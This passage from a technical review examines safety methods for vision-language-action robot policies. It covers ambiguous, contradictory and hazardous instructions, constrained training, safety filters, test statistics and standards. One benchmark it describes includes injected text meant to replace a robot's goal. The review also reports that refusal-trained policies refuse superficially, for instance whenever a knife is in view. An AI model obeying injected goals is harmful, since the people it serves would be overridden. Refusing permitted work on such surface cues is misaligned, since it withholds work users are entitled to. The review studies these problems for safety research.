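| Hazardous | "Put the foil tray in the microwave" | Refuse |

Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the scene as well as the words, since "the cup" is clear if there is only one. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several sources of ambiguity. More than one object may fit the noun, an adjective may be vague ("the large chair"), or a phrase such as "to the left of" may depend on where the speaker is standing. The verb can also be unclear, as in "deal with the cup", which could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. In the paper's main example, a surgeon asks a robot for "the vial" from a tray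 that holds both a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic.

### The instruction changes the reward but not the cost

In SafeVLA's version of the CMDP, the instruction $l$ is an input to the reward but not to the safety cost:

$$r_t = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, l), \qquad c_t = \sum_k c_k(s_t, a_t)$$

This works for hazards that are the same whatever the task, such as a knife near the edge of a table. But suppose a user says "put the mug in the sink, and keep away from the red cup", because the red cup contains someone's medicine. The policy receives the full instruction, but touching the red cup incurs no cost unless it triggers one of the five general hazard rules. Training therefore gives the policy no incentive to obey the second half of the instruction. The Lagrange multiplier doesn't help either, because it responds only to measured costs.

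Conversely, a safety constraint can penalize an action that the instruction requires. SafeVLA counts a safety violation when the robot touches dangerous equipment and changes its state, which the robot must do to follow the instruction "switch off the hob". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints apply uniformly, regardless of the instruction, and they plan to develop constraints that adapt to language.

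Adding a safety request to the prompt of an existing VLA policy does not reliably make the robot's behavior safer. Tabbara and colleagues found that such requests can have little effect on the robot's movements. A policy trained by imitation may not respond to these requests if its demonstrations never included similar ones.

### One request, two cups

Suppose there are two lidded cups on a desk, one empty and the other full of hot coffee and next to a laptop. A user points at one and says "move the cup". Nine in ten users mean the empty cup, and the rest mean the coffee. The robot can see which cup the user is pointing at, but it can't determine from the words or the image whether that cup is full.

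A quick movement always spills the coffee over the laptop, at a cost of 10. A slow one spills a few drops, at a cost of 1. The robot can also ask whether the cup is full and then choose. A quick movement earns 10 points and a slow one 8, and asking costs half a point:

| Behaviour | Expected reward | Cost if the cup is empty | Cost if it is full | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move quickly | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
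| Always move slowly | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ask, then choose | 9.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 2 on the average cost, all three behaviours qualify, and moving quickly has the highest reward. Constrained training should therefore select it, even though it soaks the laptop of every user who meant the coffee. In general, a limit of $d$ on the average cost allows a cost of up to $d/p$ under an interpretation with probability $p$, which is 20 here, so the limit permits more harm when the correct interpretation is rarer.

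The designer could instead set a limit for each interpretation $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C \mid z\big] \le d \quad \text{for every } z$$

This limit rules out always moving quickly. Of the two remaining behaviours, asking earns more reward than always moving slowly, so the limit also favours asking, which the average limit does not. However, someone has to list the possible interpretations beforehand, and training must include enough examples of each to estimate its cost.

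Asking also helps only if the robot detects that it needs to ask. Suppose it moves quickly without asking in a share $m$ of the requests to move the coffee. The expected cost for these users is then $1 + 9m$, which stays within the limit only if $m$ is at most 1/9, so the robot has to ask in at least 8/9 (about 89%) of these cases.

### Rewording and distortion

Zhang and colleagues tested how SafeVLA responds to altered instructions when it has to find an object:

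| Policy | Instruction | Success | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | Original | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| SafeVLA | Synonyms | 74.9% | 2.51 |
| SafeVLA | Different sentence structure | 82.9% | 3.96 |
| SafeVLA | Garbled text | 29.6% | 2.55 |
| SafeVLA | Changed word order | 19.5% | 1.29 |
| FLaRe | Original | 82.2% | 12.36 |
| FLaRe | Synonyms | 57.0% | 41.48 |
| SPOC | Original | 43.0% | 13.50 |
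| SPOC | Synonyms | 34.0% | 11.40 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy does not become unsafe even when confusing instructions make it fail. That is fair in comparison with FLaRe, whose cost more than tripled when synonyms replaced the original words, but three of SafeVLA's four results exceed its own limit of 2.32. Changing the sentence structure more than doubled SafeVLA's cost but hardly affected its success rate, so checking only the success rate would have missed the problem. The cost was lowest when the word order changed, but the robot then failed four times out of five. It may have been safer partly because it did less, as it was when the researchers gave it impossible tasks.

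None of these tests involves true ambiguity, because every instruction originally had one correct target. They measured whether the robot could still find that target after the wording changed. Going to the wrong object also adds nothing to the cost, because it violates none of the five hazard rules. Yet in a home, confusing a glass of water with a glass of bleach would be far worse than bumping into a chair.

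ForesightSafety-VLA, the benchmark that also penalizes near misses, covers a wider range of instructions. Lyu and colleagues ran five policies on ten of its scenarios at five levels of language variation. The first three levels, all written by people, are the standard instruction, a paraphrase and a more complex rewrite. The last two, written by a language model and checked by people, include ambiguous instructions, unsafe requests and injected text meant to replace the original goal.

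Most policies remained fairly stable over the first three levels, but at the last two, safe success dropped and safety costs rose sharply. This suggests that ordinary rewording is a minor problem for these policies compared with unclear or malicious instructions. The combined results for the last two levels do not show how much each kind of instruction contributed to the decline, which matters because a policy that guesses wrongly between two cups needs a different remedy from one that obeys an attacker.

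### Carrying on with an impossible task

If a robot fails at an impossible task, it may have recognised the problem and stopped, or it may have tried and fumbled. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, separate these possibilities by running each policy twice from the same starting position, once with a valid instruction and once with a faulty one. They tested eight VLA policies on tabletop tasks from LIBERO with four kinds of fault. These are averages over the eight policies, with kitchen examples added for illustration:

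| Fault | Example | Success with the valid instruction | Original task completed despite the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Put the mug in the sink and leave it where it is | 90.5% | 69.9% |
| Missing object | Pick up the teapot, when there is none | 89.8% | 64.3% |
| False location | Take the mug left of the plate, when it is on the right | 89.7% | 51.0% |
| Physically impossible | Put the sink in the mug | 91.6% | 46.6% |

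With contradictory instructions, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the original task almost as often as with valid ones (93.8% against 95.0%). OpenVLA's overall success fell much further, from 78.7% to 22.5%, but in the cases where it had succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the faulty one, its hand still moved on average 69% as far towards the original target. Across all eight policies, this figure ranged from 59% to 74%. Movements in these failed attempts were only 13% to 37% smaller than in the valid runs. Hou and colleagues call this pattern failed persistence, and a benchmark that counted every failure as a refusal would make an incompetent policy look cautious.

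Telling the policies to check the instruction first did not reliably help. With this addition, $\pi_0$-FAST's completion rate fell by 20.8 percentage points on the faulty tasks, but also by 38.8 points on the valid ones. No policy improved on all four measures of its movements.

Acting on an instruction that doesn't match the scene is not always wrong. If someone asks for the teapot and the only pot on the table is a coffee pot, they may want that one. The policies also had no standard way to refuse, and they had been adapted to LIBERO, where they could often infer the task from the scene alone. However, Hou and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Hsieh and colleagues trained a VLA policy to detect false premises and offer a clarification or correction before acting.

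Constrained training alone does not discourage a robot from attempting an impossible goal, because the safety cost penalises collisions along the way but not the attempt itself. SafeVLA slows down when it makes no progress, which limits the damage, but only after the robot has begun to move.

### Clear instructions that are dangerous to follow

An instruction can also be clear, possible and harmful. *HazardArena* (2026) tests this with pairs of matched scenarios, one safe and one hazardous. Heating a ceramic dish and heating a foil tray in a microwave would make such a pair, because both require much the same skills. Fine-tuning VLA policies only on the safe tasks improved their performance on those tasks, but they also carried out the hazardous versions more often. The same pattern appeared on a physical Franka arm. Training on harmless tasks can therefore make a policy more dangerous if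 the policy doesn't also learn when not to act.

*HazardArena* also tested two remedies. The first used a vision-language model to check the situation while the robot was running, but this caught only the dangers that the model could recognise. The second added examples of refusal to the training data, which led policies to respond to superficial patterns. For example, a policy trained this way might refuse whenever a knife is in view, even if someone only wants the knife put away.

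A safety cost for completing hazardous tasks would help, but limiting the average cost has the same weakness as in the cup example. If 5% of instructions are hazardous and obeying each one has a safety cost of 10, a policy that obeys them all has an average cost of only 0.5. Hazardous instructions need their own constraint, with a much lower threshold.

### Costs that depend on the words

A more flexible approach is to make the instruction $l$ an input to the cost, so that $c(s,a)$ becomes $c(s,a,l)$. Touching the red cup then incurs a cost only when the user has asked the robot to keep away from it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) tried this before VLA policies existed, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. They trained one network to translate a written constraint into a representation of forbidden states, and a second to act on that representation. In their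 HazardWorld benchmark, this reduced violations by a factor of 1.8 and raised rewards by up to 11 times compared with earlier approaches. They still considered the benchmark a significant challenge for learning agents.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) comes closer to SafeVLA's method. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a sentence describing a hazard to avoid. A predictor based on a pretrained language model uses this sentence to predict the cost of each situation, and PPO-Lagrangian trains the agent on the predicted costs instead of the true ones. The agent learned to behave more safely. However, the predictor sometimes classified risky but permitted actions as violations, which made the agent more cautious than the constraint required. The agents moved through simple simulated worlds and did not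 control robots from camera images.

Tabbara and colleagues applied the idea to robot arms in 2026, using a reachability critic. The vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes the camera images, the robot's state and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The critic uses this encoding to estimate whether a proposed action is safe, so the safety of a movement can depend on the sentence. If the critic rates the action unsafe, a safety filter looks for a similar action that the critic rates safe.

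They compared this filter with separate filters, each trained for a single constraint. All the filters in this table worked from camera images:

| Task | Measure | No filter | One filter for all constraints | Separate filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Episodes with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% | 56% |
| Pick and place | Task success | 100% | 40% | 54% |
| Wipe a table | Episodes with a forbidden collision | 84% | 72% | 58% |
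| Wipe a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | Only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 80% | 74% |
| Stack three blocks | Stack completed | 0% | 52% | 34% |

The general filter uses the sentence. In pick-and-place scenes with two objects, the robot hit the forbidden object in 26% of the runs that headed towards it, and touched the permitted one in 74% of the runs that headed towards that. But the 46% collision rate is still very high, and wiping almost stopped. This is partly because the fixed scripts controlling the arm could not plan a route around an obstacle, so the robot often jittered in front of it. Better vision alone would not be enough, since the general filter had the same collision rate in pick-and-place when it received the true object positions.

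The filter hardly distinguished between forbidden and permitted objects that it had not seen in training. In pick-and-place, the collision rate for forbidden objects rose to 52%, while the robot touched permitted objects in 60% of runs. In another test, the sentence named a coloured cube, but the only object of that colour was a cylinder. The robot grasped the object of that colour in 64% of episodes. Tabbara and colleagues point out that whether this is correct depends on what the user wanted. A filter that follows language can therefore receive ambiguous and impossible instructions itself.

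### Deciding when to ask

A cost that depends on the instruction is little help if the robot has misunderstood it, so some methods let the robot ask for clarification. Ding and colleagues tested whether current models can tell when they need to ask. Their benchmark has about 22,000 instructions for more than 700 scanned indoor scenes, and models must classify each instruction as clear or ambiguous. Without special training, ten existing models classified between 48% and 64% of the instructions correctly. Ding and colleagues' own method, AmbiVer, reached 66%. It gathers views of every object that might match the instruction, adds a map of the room, and gives both to a vision-language model.

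For instructions that fit several objects, such as "move the cup", the balance between missed ambiguity and unnecessary questions varies widely:

| Model | Ambiguous instructions recognised | Clear instructions classified as ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Robin3D | 7% | 6% |
| AmbiVer | 54% | 32% |
| LLaVA-3D | 60% | 46% |
| LLaVA-Video | 90% | 79% |

Only LLaVA-Video exceeds the 89% required in the cup example, but a robot using it would also question four out of five clear instructions. Fine-tuning considerably improved the ten existing models, which then correctly classified 77% to 83% of all instructions in a separate test set, compared with 85% for AmbiVer. No robot acted on these classifications, and instructions in real homes may be harder to classify because the benchmark includes only instructions on which three annotators agreed.

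*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies conformal prediction to robots whose plans come from a language model. This statistical method turns the model's unreliable confidence values into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if the set contains only one option and asks for help if it contains more.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extend this to the robot's movements. The earlier method assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses, which is often untrue. Their robot samples ten possible action sequences and predicts the result of each with a world model. A vision-language model then describes these results in words and assigns a probability to each distinct result and to "none of the above".

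To decide which options to keep, they first collect 80 examples with known answers. For each one, they compute

$$\kappa = 1 - p_{\min}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability the model gave to any correct answer. For a target of 85%, they take the 69th smallest of the 80 values. If this is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to moving the empty cup, 0.35 to moving the coffee and 0.05 to "none of the above". Two options remain, so the robot asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a human correction, which also serves as training data.

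The method still depends on the quality of the original probabilities, because an overconfident model forces it to keep too many options. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might have meant before it judges the results. If someone says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side", the list has to include the possibility that the person may be left-handed. Asking the model to reason step by step instead often made it treat clear instructions as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked a question almost every time.

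In one test, a real robot arm had to place a cup in a "clean" or a "dirty" bin, and some instructions did not specify which. When a vision-language model chose among the sampled movements without calibration, success rose by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but by only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points for the ambiguous instructions, but there were only 20 of them, so the gain is three more successes. The paper's introduction reports a 30% improvement over uncalibrated selection, which may include a further gain from retraining on human corrections.

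The 85% guarantee is also an average across all requests. If 10% of requests concern hot coffee, the robot could misjudge every one of them and still meet the target. Calibrating separately for requests that involve dangerous objects would fix this, but would require enough examples of such requests.

No published method appears to combine either approach with constrained training of a VLA policy. Tabbara and colleagues' filter corrects scripted controllers as they run, and Yuan and colleagues tested their method on diffusion policies that do not take language as input. Such a combination seems feasible in simulation. Simulator data identify which object is the red cup, so a training program could generate requests to avoid it and count a violation whenever the robot disobeys. Asking for clarification could be an additional action with a small penalty, as in the cup example. The safety critic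 would then need the instruction as an input, and the policy would need a separate limit for each kind of request, so that obeying many harmless requests could not offset a few disastrous violations.

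## Deployment outside the training conditions

Even when the instruction is clear, a robot in a new home may do more harm than its cost threshold allowed in training, because the constraint covers only the scenes it trained in. Developers have tested policies outside those scenes mainly by recolouring simulated houses and moving obstacles. Some also add a safety filter, which corrects the policy's movements while the robot runs, but the filter must also work in unfamiliar scenes.

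### An average over the training houses

With the scenes written out, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\big[J_C(\pi, e)\big] \le d$$

where $e$ is a house and $P$ is the distribution of training houses. A buyer has one home. It may be unlike anything in $P$, and even if it is typical, a low average does not rule out a high cost there.

The Lagrange multiplier is used only during training, so collisions with furniture in a new home do not change the policy, however frequent they are. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA also use the safety critic only during training, and it has shaped the policy's behaviour only in situations that came up then.

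Keeping the critic as a run-time filter would help only if its estimates stayed accurate on unfamiliar images. In changed conditions, Shithil and Liu's best critic detected only 57% of the unsafe runs.

### New colours and new light

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA in houses with altered colours, lighting and materials. The colour change affects walls, floors, doors, windows and ceilings, and the material change gives objects new textures, including the one the robot is looking for. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the cost per episode:

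| Condition | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.5% / 1.85 | 92.8% / 0.37 | 63.7% / 8.98 |
| Colour | 80.4% / 3.10 | 90.2% / 1.82 | 60.2% / 15.34 |
| Light | 83.3% / 2.49 | 92.8% / 0.69 | 60.5% / 8.52 |
| Material | 83.9% / 2.98 | 91.6% / 0.64 | 65.3% / 8.24 |
| All three | 81.7% / 3.21 | 90.3% / 0.41 | 58.9% / 12.50 |

The cost threshold for finding an object was 2.32. Every visual change raised the cost to between 7% and 38% above that threshold, while the success rate fell by at most 6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety benefits largely survive. That conclusion is fair in comparison with FLaRe, whose cost was 12.36 in normal conditions, but the policy no longer met its own limit. Noise in the camera images also raised the cost, to 2.64, and flipping the images raised it to 3.54.

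Some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance. All three changes together should be at least as hard as the colour change alone, but they led to a lower cost on both tasks that involve picking something up. The increase in the first column is better supported, because Tayal and Nambi ran similar tests on SafeVLA and measured costs of 3.42 with new colours, 2.33 with new light and 3.27 with both.

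SafeVLA's written constraint discounts later costs, but the test cost compared with the threshold counts every violation in full. If violations were spread evenly over 600 steps, discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ would reduce their total to about a sixth, and a test cost of 3.21 would easily satisfy the written constraint. However, Zhang and colleagues derived the threshold from FLaRe's cumulative cost of 11.60 and also compare it with full costs. The full count is also the relevant one for someone whose furniture the robot damages.

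ShieldVLA performed better under the same kinds of change. When the household robot only had to navigate, its cost fell from 1.44 to between 0.77 and 1.17. When it also had to fetch an object, its cost rose from 5.50 to at most 7.18, still below the budget of 8.67. The wheeled robot was already over its budget of 3.0 in normal conditions, and its cost rose from 6.90 to 10.7 when both colour and light changed.

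This robustness probably comes from ShieldVLA's policy having learned to keep a larger distance from obstacles, which leaves room for errors in perception. Tayal and Nambi instead attribute it to the critic becoming more cautious on unfamiliar images, so that the gate closes earlier and steers the policy into recovery. But the gate cannot explain the results of these tests, because it only affects training and the finished policy runs without it.

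### Unfamiliar buildings and moved obstacles

Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeVLA in DivScene, a set of simulated scenes of 81 types, including shops, offices and hospitals. It succeeded 39% of the time, with an average cost of 1.0, lower than in the ordinary test. FLaRe succeeded about as often (37%), but its cost was 10.5, so the cost limit clearly still made a difference. SafeVLA's low absolute cost is harder to interpret, because the policy usually failed and, as with impossible tasks, may have done less. The scenes may also contain fewer things to hit. Both policies had their lowest costs in the scenes labelled safety-critical, which include hospitals and kitchens.

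SafeDojo's developers tested a smaller change. After training on Level I of SafeLIBERO, they tested on Level II, where the obstacle stands farther from the object but in the robot's path. These are the safe success rates:

| Method | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.00% | 43.38% |
| SafeVLA | 45.00% | 49.50% |
| SafeDojo | 53.25% | 49.62% |

*SafeDojo* describes its lead on Level II as marginal. The lead amounts to one episode out of 800 (50 for each of 16 tasks). The imitation policy did better on Level II than on Level I, so Level II is not harder overall. From Level I to Level II, SafeVLA's advantage over imitation stayed at about 6 percentage points, but SafeDojo's shrank from 14 points to 6. More than half of SafeDojo's gain from practising in predicted video was therefore specific to the obstacle positions it had practised with.

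### From the simulator to a real arm

A real robot changes the images and the physics at the same time. For SafeVLA's hardware trial, in which a two-armed robot picked up objects, Zhang and colleagues describe four measures:

- Pretrained vision models convert the camera images into the positions and orientations of objects, so the policy does not have to interpret noisy real images itself.
- The policy outputs movements of the hand or higher-level commands, and a separate controller turns them into motor signals.
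- The simulator's settings, such as controller gains and the duration of each action, are tuned until the simulated robot moves like the real one.
- The same software for estimating positions and computing joint angles runs in simulation and on the robot.

These measures make transfer easier partly by changing the policy's input. In the simulated houses, SafeVLA worked directly from two cameras. If it instead receives object positions from a vision model, it has no information about objects that the model misses, however cautious its training has made it. Wine glasses are likely to be among them, because depth cameras often fail on transparent objects.

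SafeDojo instead combined collisions from simulation with a few safe demonstrations on the real arm, and the arm then avoided a box on a table in most attempts. Neither project measured the same safety cost in simulation and on hardware, so it is unknown how well a cost limit met in simulation holds on the real robot.

### Checking each movement as it happens

A safety filter can enforce a limit in the new home itself. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one called AEGIS that works with existing VLA policies and needs no retraining. It uses a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ of the robot's situation that is positive when the situation is safe. Here $h$ is the distance between the robot's hand and an obstacle. The filter looks for the action closest to the one the policy proposed that satisfies

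$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes. AEGIS uses $\alpha = 10$ per second. When the hand is 5 cm from a wine glass, it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, at 1 cm only at 0.1 m/s, and at zero distance not at all. If the policy proposes 0.3 m/s straight towards the glass from 2 cm away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2 m/s. Sideways movement does not bring the hand closer, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

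The difficult part for AEGIS is locating the obstacle, such as a glass. A vision-language model first identifies the single most critical obstacle from the instruction and the scene. A detector locates that object in the image, and depth cameras supply a cloud of points on its surface. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as likely errors and fits an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the rest. Another ellipsoid represents the robot's hand. Correcting a movement then takes about a third of a millisecond.

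Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never touch the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. In their tests, 31% of episodes still included a collision. They attribute these collisions to misidentified or badly located obstacles, to discarding too many points, and to the rest of the arm, which the filter does not protect.

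### Two verdicts on AEGIS

Hu and colleagues also created SafeLIBERO, the benchmark that SafeDojo's developers later used to compare AEGIS with their own method. The two sets of results look very different. Each cell gives the value without AEGIS, followed by the value with it:

| Policy and level | Task success | Collision-free episodes | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, both levels | 57.8% → 67.5% | 17.1% → 68.9% | not given |
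| OpenVLA-OFT, Level I | 52.1% → 32.4% | 63.9% → 81.5% | 39.0% → 28.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Level II | 52.1% → 33.1% | 70.6% → 88.5% | 43.4% → 30.5% |

AEGIS prevented collisions in both comparisons. With OpenVLA-OFT, however, the robot often failed to finish the task, so its safe success rate was lower than with no filter. The original experiments do not include a safe success rate, but the figures in the first row are consistent with one from 36% to 67.5%.

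The starting policies explain part of the contrast. $\pi_{0.5}$ hit something in 83% of episodes, and the obstacles it knocked over often blocked the target, so preventing collisions also helped it succeed. SafeDojo's version of OpenVLA-OFT had learned from collision-free demonstrations, so it had less to gain from the filter but was still subject to its side effects. The filter makes the robot safer but also creates a distribution shift. Hu and colleagues observed that it can push the hand into positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically and never return to the task. SafeDojo's developers also ran AEGIS themselves, and other settings might have suited their policy better.

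*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports higher success rates for AEGIS, which completed between 68% and 92% of attempts at each task in one group. But these figures average to the same values that Hu and colleagues published for that group in tests where the policy could move the hand but not rotate it, so they are probably copied and do not count as a replication. The headline results also differ depending on whether the policy could rotate the hand. The abstract of *VLSA* on Hugging Face gives gains of 59% in collision avoidance and 17% in task success, which match the tests without rotation. With rotation, the gains are 52 and 10 percentage points.

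On SafeDojo's real arms, the policy with the AEGIS filter completed 9 of 50 attempts and touched the box in 1 of them. Without the filter, it completed 10 and touched the box in 5.

### When the obstacle moves

AEGIS identifies the obstacle with a large model that is too slow to run at every step, so if someone moves the wine glass afterwards, the filter keeps the robot away from the glass's old position. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the large model by using information from inside the policy.

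A VLA policy contains many attention heads, which determine how strongly each part of the image influences the next action. Park and colleagues found that one head in $\pi_{0.5}$ reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. For each object, their filter, KNOWS, adds up this head's attention over several recent images and divides the total by the area the object covers, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. It treats the object with the highest score as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object scores clearly higher than the rest, it treats them all as obstacles. A small vision network tracks the objects, and the filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just fast enough for a robot that acts 20 times a second.

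For comparison, Park and colleagues built a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updates it. They also added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for a second and a half. Each cell gives the average safe success rate over four groups of tasks, followed by the share of episodes with a collision:

| Filter | Level I | Level II | Level III (moving) |
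|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% / 88% | 20% / 77% | 21% / 76% |
| Fixed obstacle position | 63% / 18% | 56% / 24% | 26% / 71% |
| KNOWS | 60% / 24% | 54% / 31% | 56% / 27% |

When the obstacle moved, the fixed filter was hardly better than no filter, and KNOWS reduced the collision rate by a further 44 percentage points. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than the fixed filter, which had perfect information about their positions.

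With KNOWS, the robot still collided in about a quarter or more of episodes at every level. Like AEGIS, KNOWS protects only the hand, and Park and colleagues describe its margin as practical, not as a formal certificate. It also depends on the policy's attention. In an unfamiliar kitchen, $\pi_{0.5}$ may attend to the wrong object, and the filter would then exclude that object from the obstacles. Attention early in the attempt may give some warning of this. In 80 recorded episodes, early attention to the correct object separated later successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89.

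### Training with the filter in place

A policy that has never practised with a filter may not know how to continue after a correction. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, address this by training the two together. A reachability critic estimates the worst harm ahead, $Q_h(s,a)$, which is positive if a violation is coming. A second network, the filter, learns to turn each proposed action $a$ into a corrected action $a'$ by minimising

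$$\|a' - a\|^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\ Q_h(s,a') + \delta\big)$$

The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions the critic rates as unsafe, with a safety margin $\delta$. The weight $\lambda$ grows during training until the second term dominates. If every available action leads to a violation, the formula favours the least harmful one, whereas a filter with a hard constraint would have no solution.

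The task policy then trains with the filter on and learns from the task reward alone. If it proposes swinging the hand at the wine glass and the filter redirects the hand, the policy learns to complete the task from where that detour leaves it. Recovery RL records such detours similarly, but FAITH keeps its filter after training.

In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk while staying clear of a protected region that represented a person. With a learned safety filter, it had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. When a strong push made a fall unavoidable, it learned to fall away from the person. The policies also ran on a real humanoid, but only as a demonstration. Neither robot followed language or used a VLA policy. The paper's guarantee applies to a perfect filter, not to the learned one. A VLA version would need a critic that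 judges camera images, and that critic would make errors in a new home.

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish physical safety, which depends on where objects are and how they move, from semantic safety, which depends on what the objects are. A robot that lays a blanket on a space heater may cause a fire later without ever coming close to a collision. They consider it infeasible to list all such hazards in advance. A filter that treats every object as an ellipsoid cannot prevent the robot from covering the heater, and a cost function will not discourage it without a rule for that hazard.

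### How many episodes a claim needs

Suppose a developer tests a robot in $n$ independent episodes and sees no violation. The true violation rate $p$ could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no violation is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
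|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

SafeDojo tested each real task with ten attempts, which can reveal a large difference between methods but cannot establish that a robot is safe. To support a claim that violations occur in at most 1 in 10,000 episodes, a robot completing ten episodes a day would need to run for more than eight years without a violation. A hundred robots could complete the same number of episodes in a month, but a single violation would raise the requirement to about 47,000 episodes, and any update to the policy's weights would restart the count.

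The table bounds how often failures occur but not how severe they are, so it gives even less assurance about average cost. If 1.5% of episodes were as costly as FLaRe's worst, which had 358 violations, the average cost would be 5.3, more than twice SafeVLA's threshold. A test of 200 episodes would still have a 5% chance of including none of these costly episodes.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Thirty thousand episodes in simulated houses can't establish how often a robot will commit violations in real ones, and the same number in one kitchen provides little evidence about other kitchens. To claim with 95% confidence that a robot works without a violation in 99% of homes, a developer would have to test it in 299 randomly chosen homes and see no violations.

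Current VLA policies do not yet need such long tests. SafeDojo's policies hit an obstacle in 27% of their Level I episodes, and a few dozen attempts are enough to show that this rate is too high.

### What standards and the law require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition incorporated the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants in homes. Both require the manufacturer to identify each hazard, estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, and reduce the risk. Robot safety standards do not set a permitted average number of violations. Where the robot relies on a control function to protect people, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, that function must meet a reliability requirement, commonly performance level d under ISO 13849, which means less than one dangerous failure per million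 hours.

SafeVLA averaged 1.85 violations per episode when it searched for an object, which would be at least 11 an hour if each step took a second. A protective function is expected to have no more than one dangerous failure per million hours. The two rates measure different things, since most of SafeVLA's violations are bumps and a dangerous failure is the loss of the protective function, but the gap is still too large for such a policy to serve as the protective function. Testing could not show that a policy met the required rate, because that would take about 340 years of failure-free operation. Engineers normally establish such rates by calculation, from the known failure rates of components and from redundant designs, but no comparable calculation exists for a neural network given unfamiliar images.

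From January 2027, the European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. Manufacturers must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them first through design, then through protective measures, and only then through warnings. For machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the control system must not cause actions outside the defined task and movement space. An independent body must assess any component that ensures a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A learned filter like FAITH's could fall into this category if the manufacturer relied on it to protect people.

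These rules are hard to apply to a general-purpose household robot, because its owner chooses its tasks. The manufacturer would probably have to limit those tasks to a list that a risk assessment can cover.

Average-cost results could support such an assessment but would not be sufficient on their own. They combine hazards such as corners, hobs and falling knives into a single total, and a simulated average does not show the risk from each hazard or in a particular home. The same experiments would be more useful if developers published violation rates for each hazard, with upper bounds and a description of the conditions tested. An assessor could then estimate how often the policy would depend on its protective functions. A policy that rarely swings the arm at people needs the emergency stop less often, but the stop still has to work when that happens. Engineers can build the stop and fixed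 limits on speed and reach into the arm's controller, so that these protections apply regardless of what the policy outputs.
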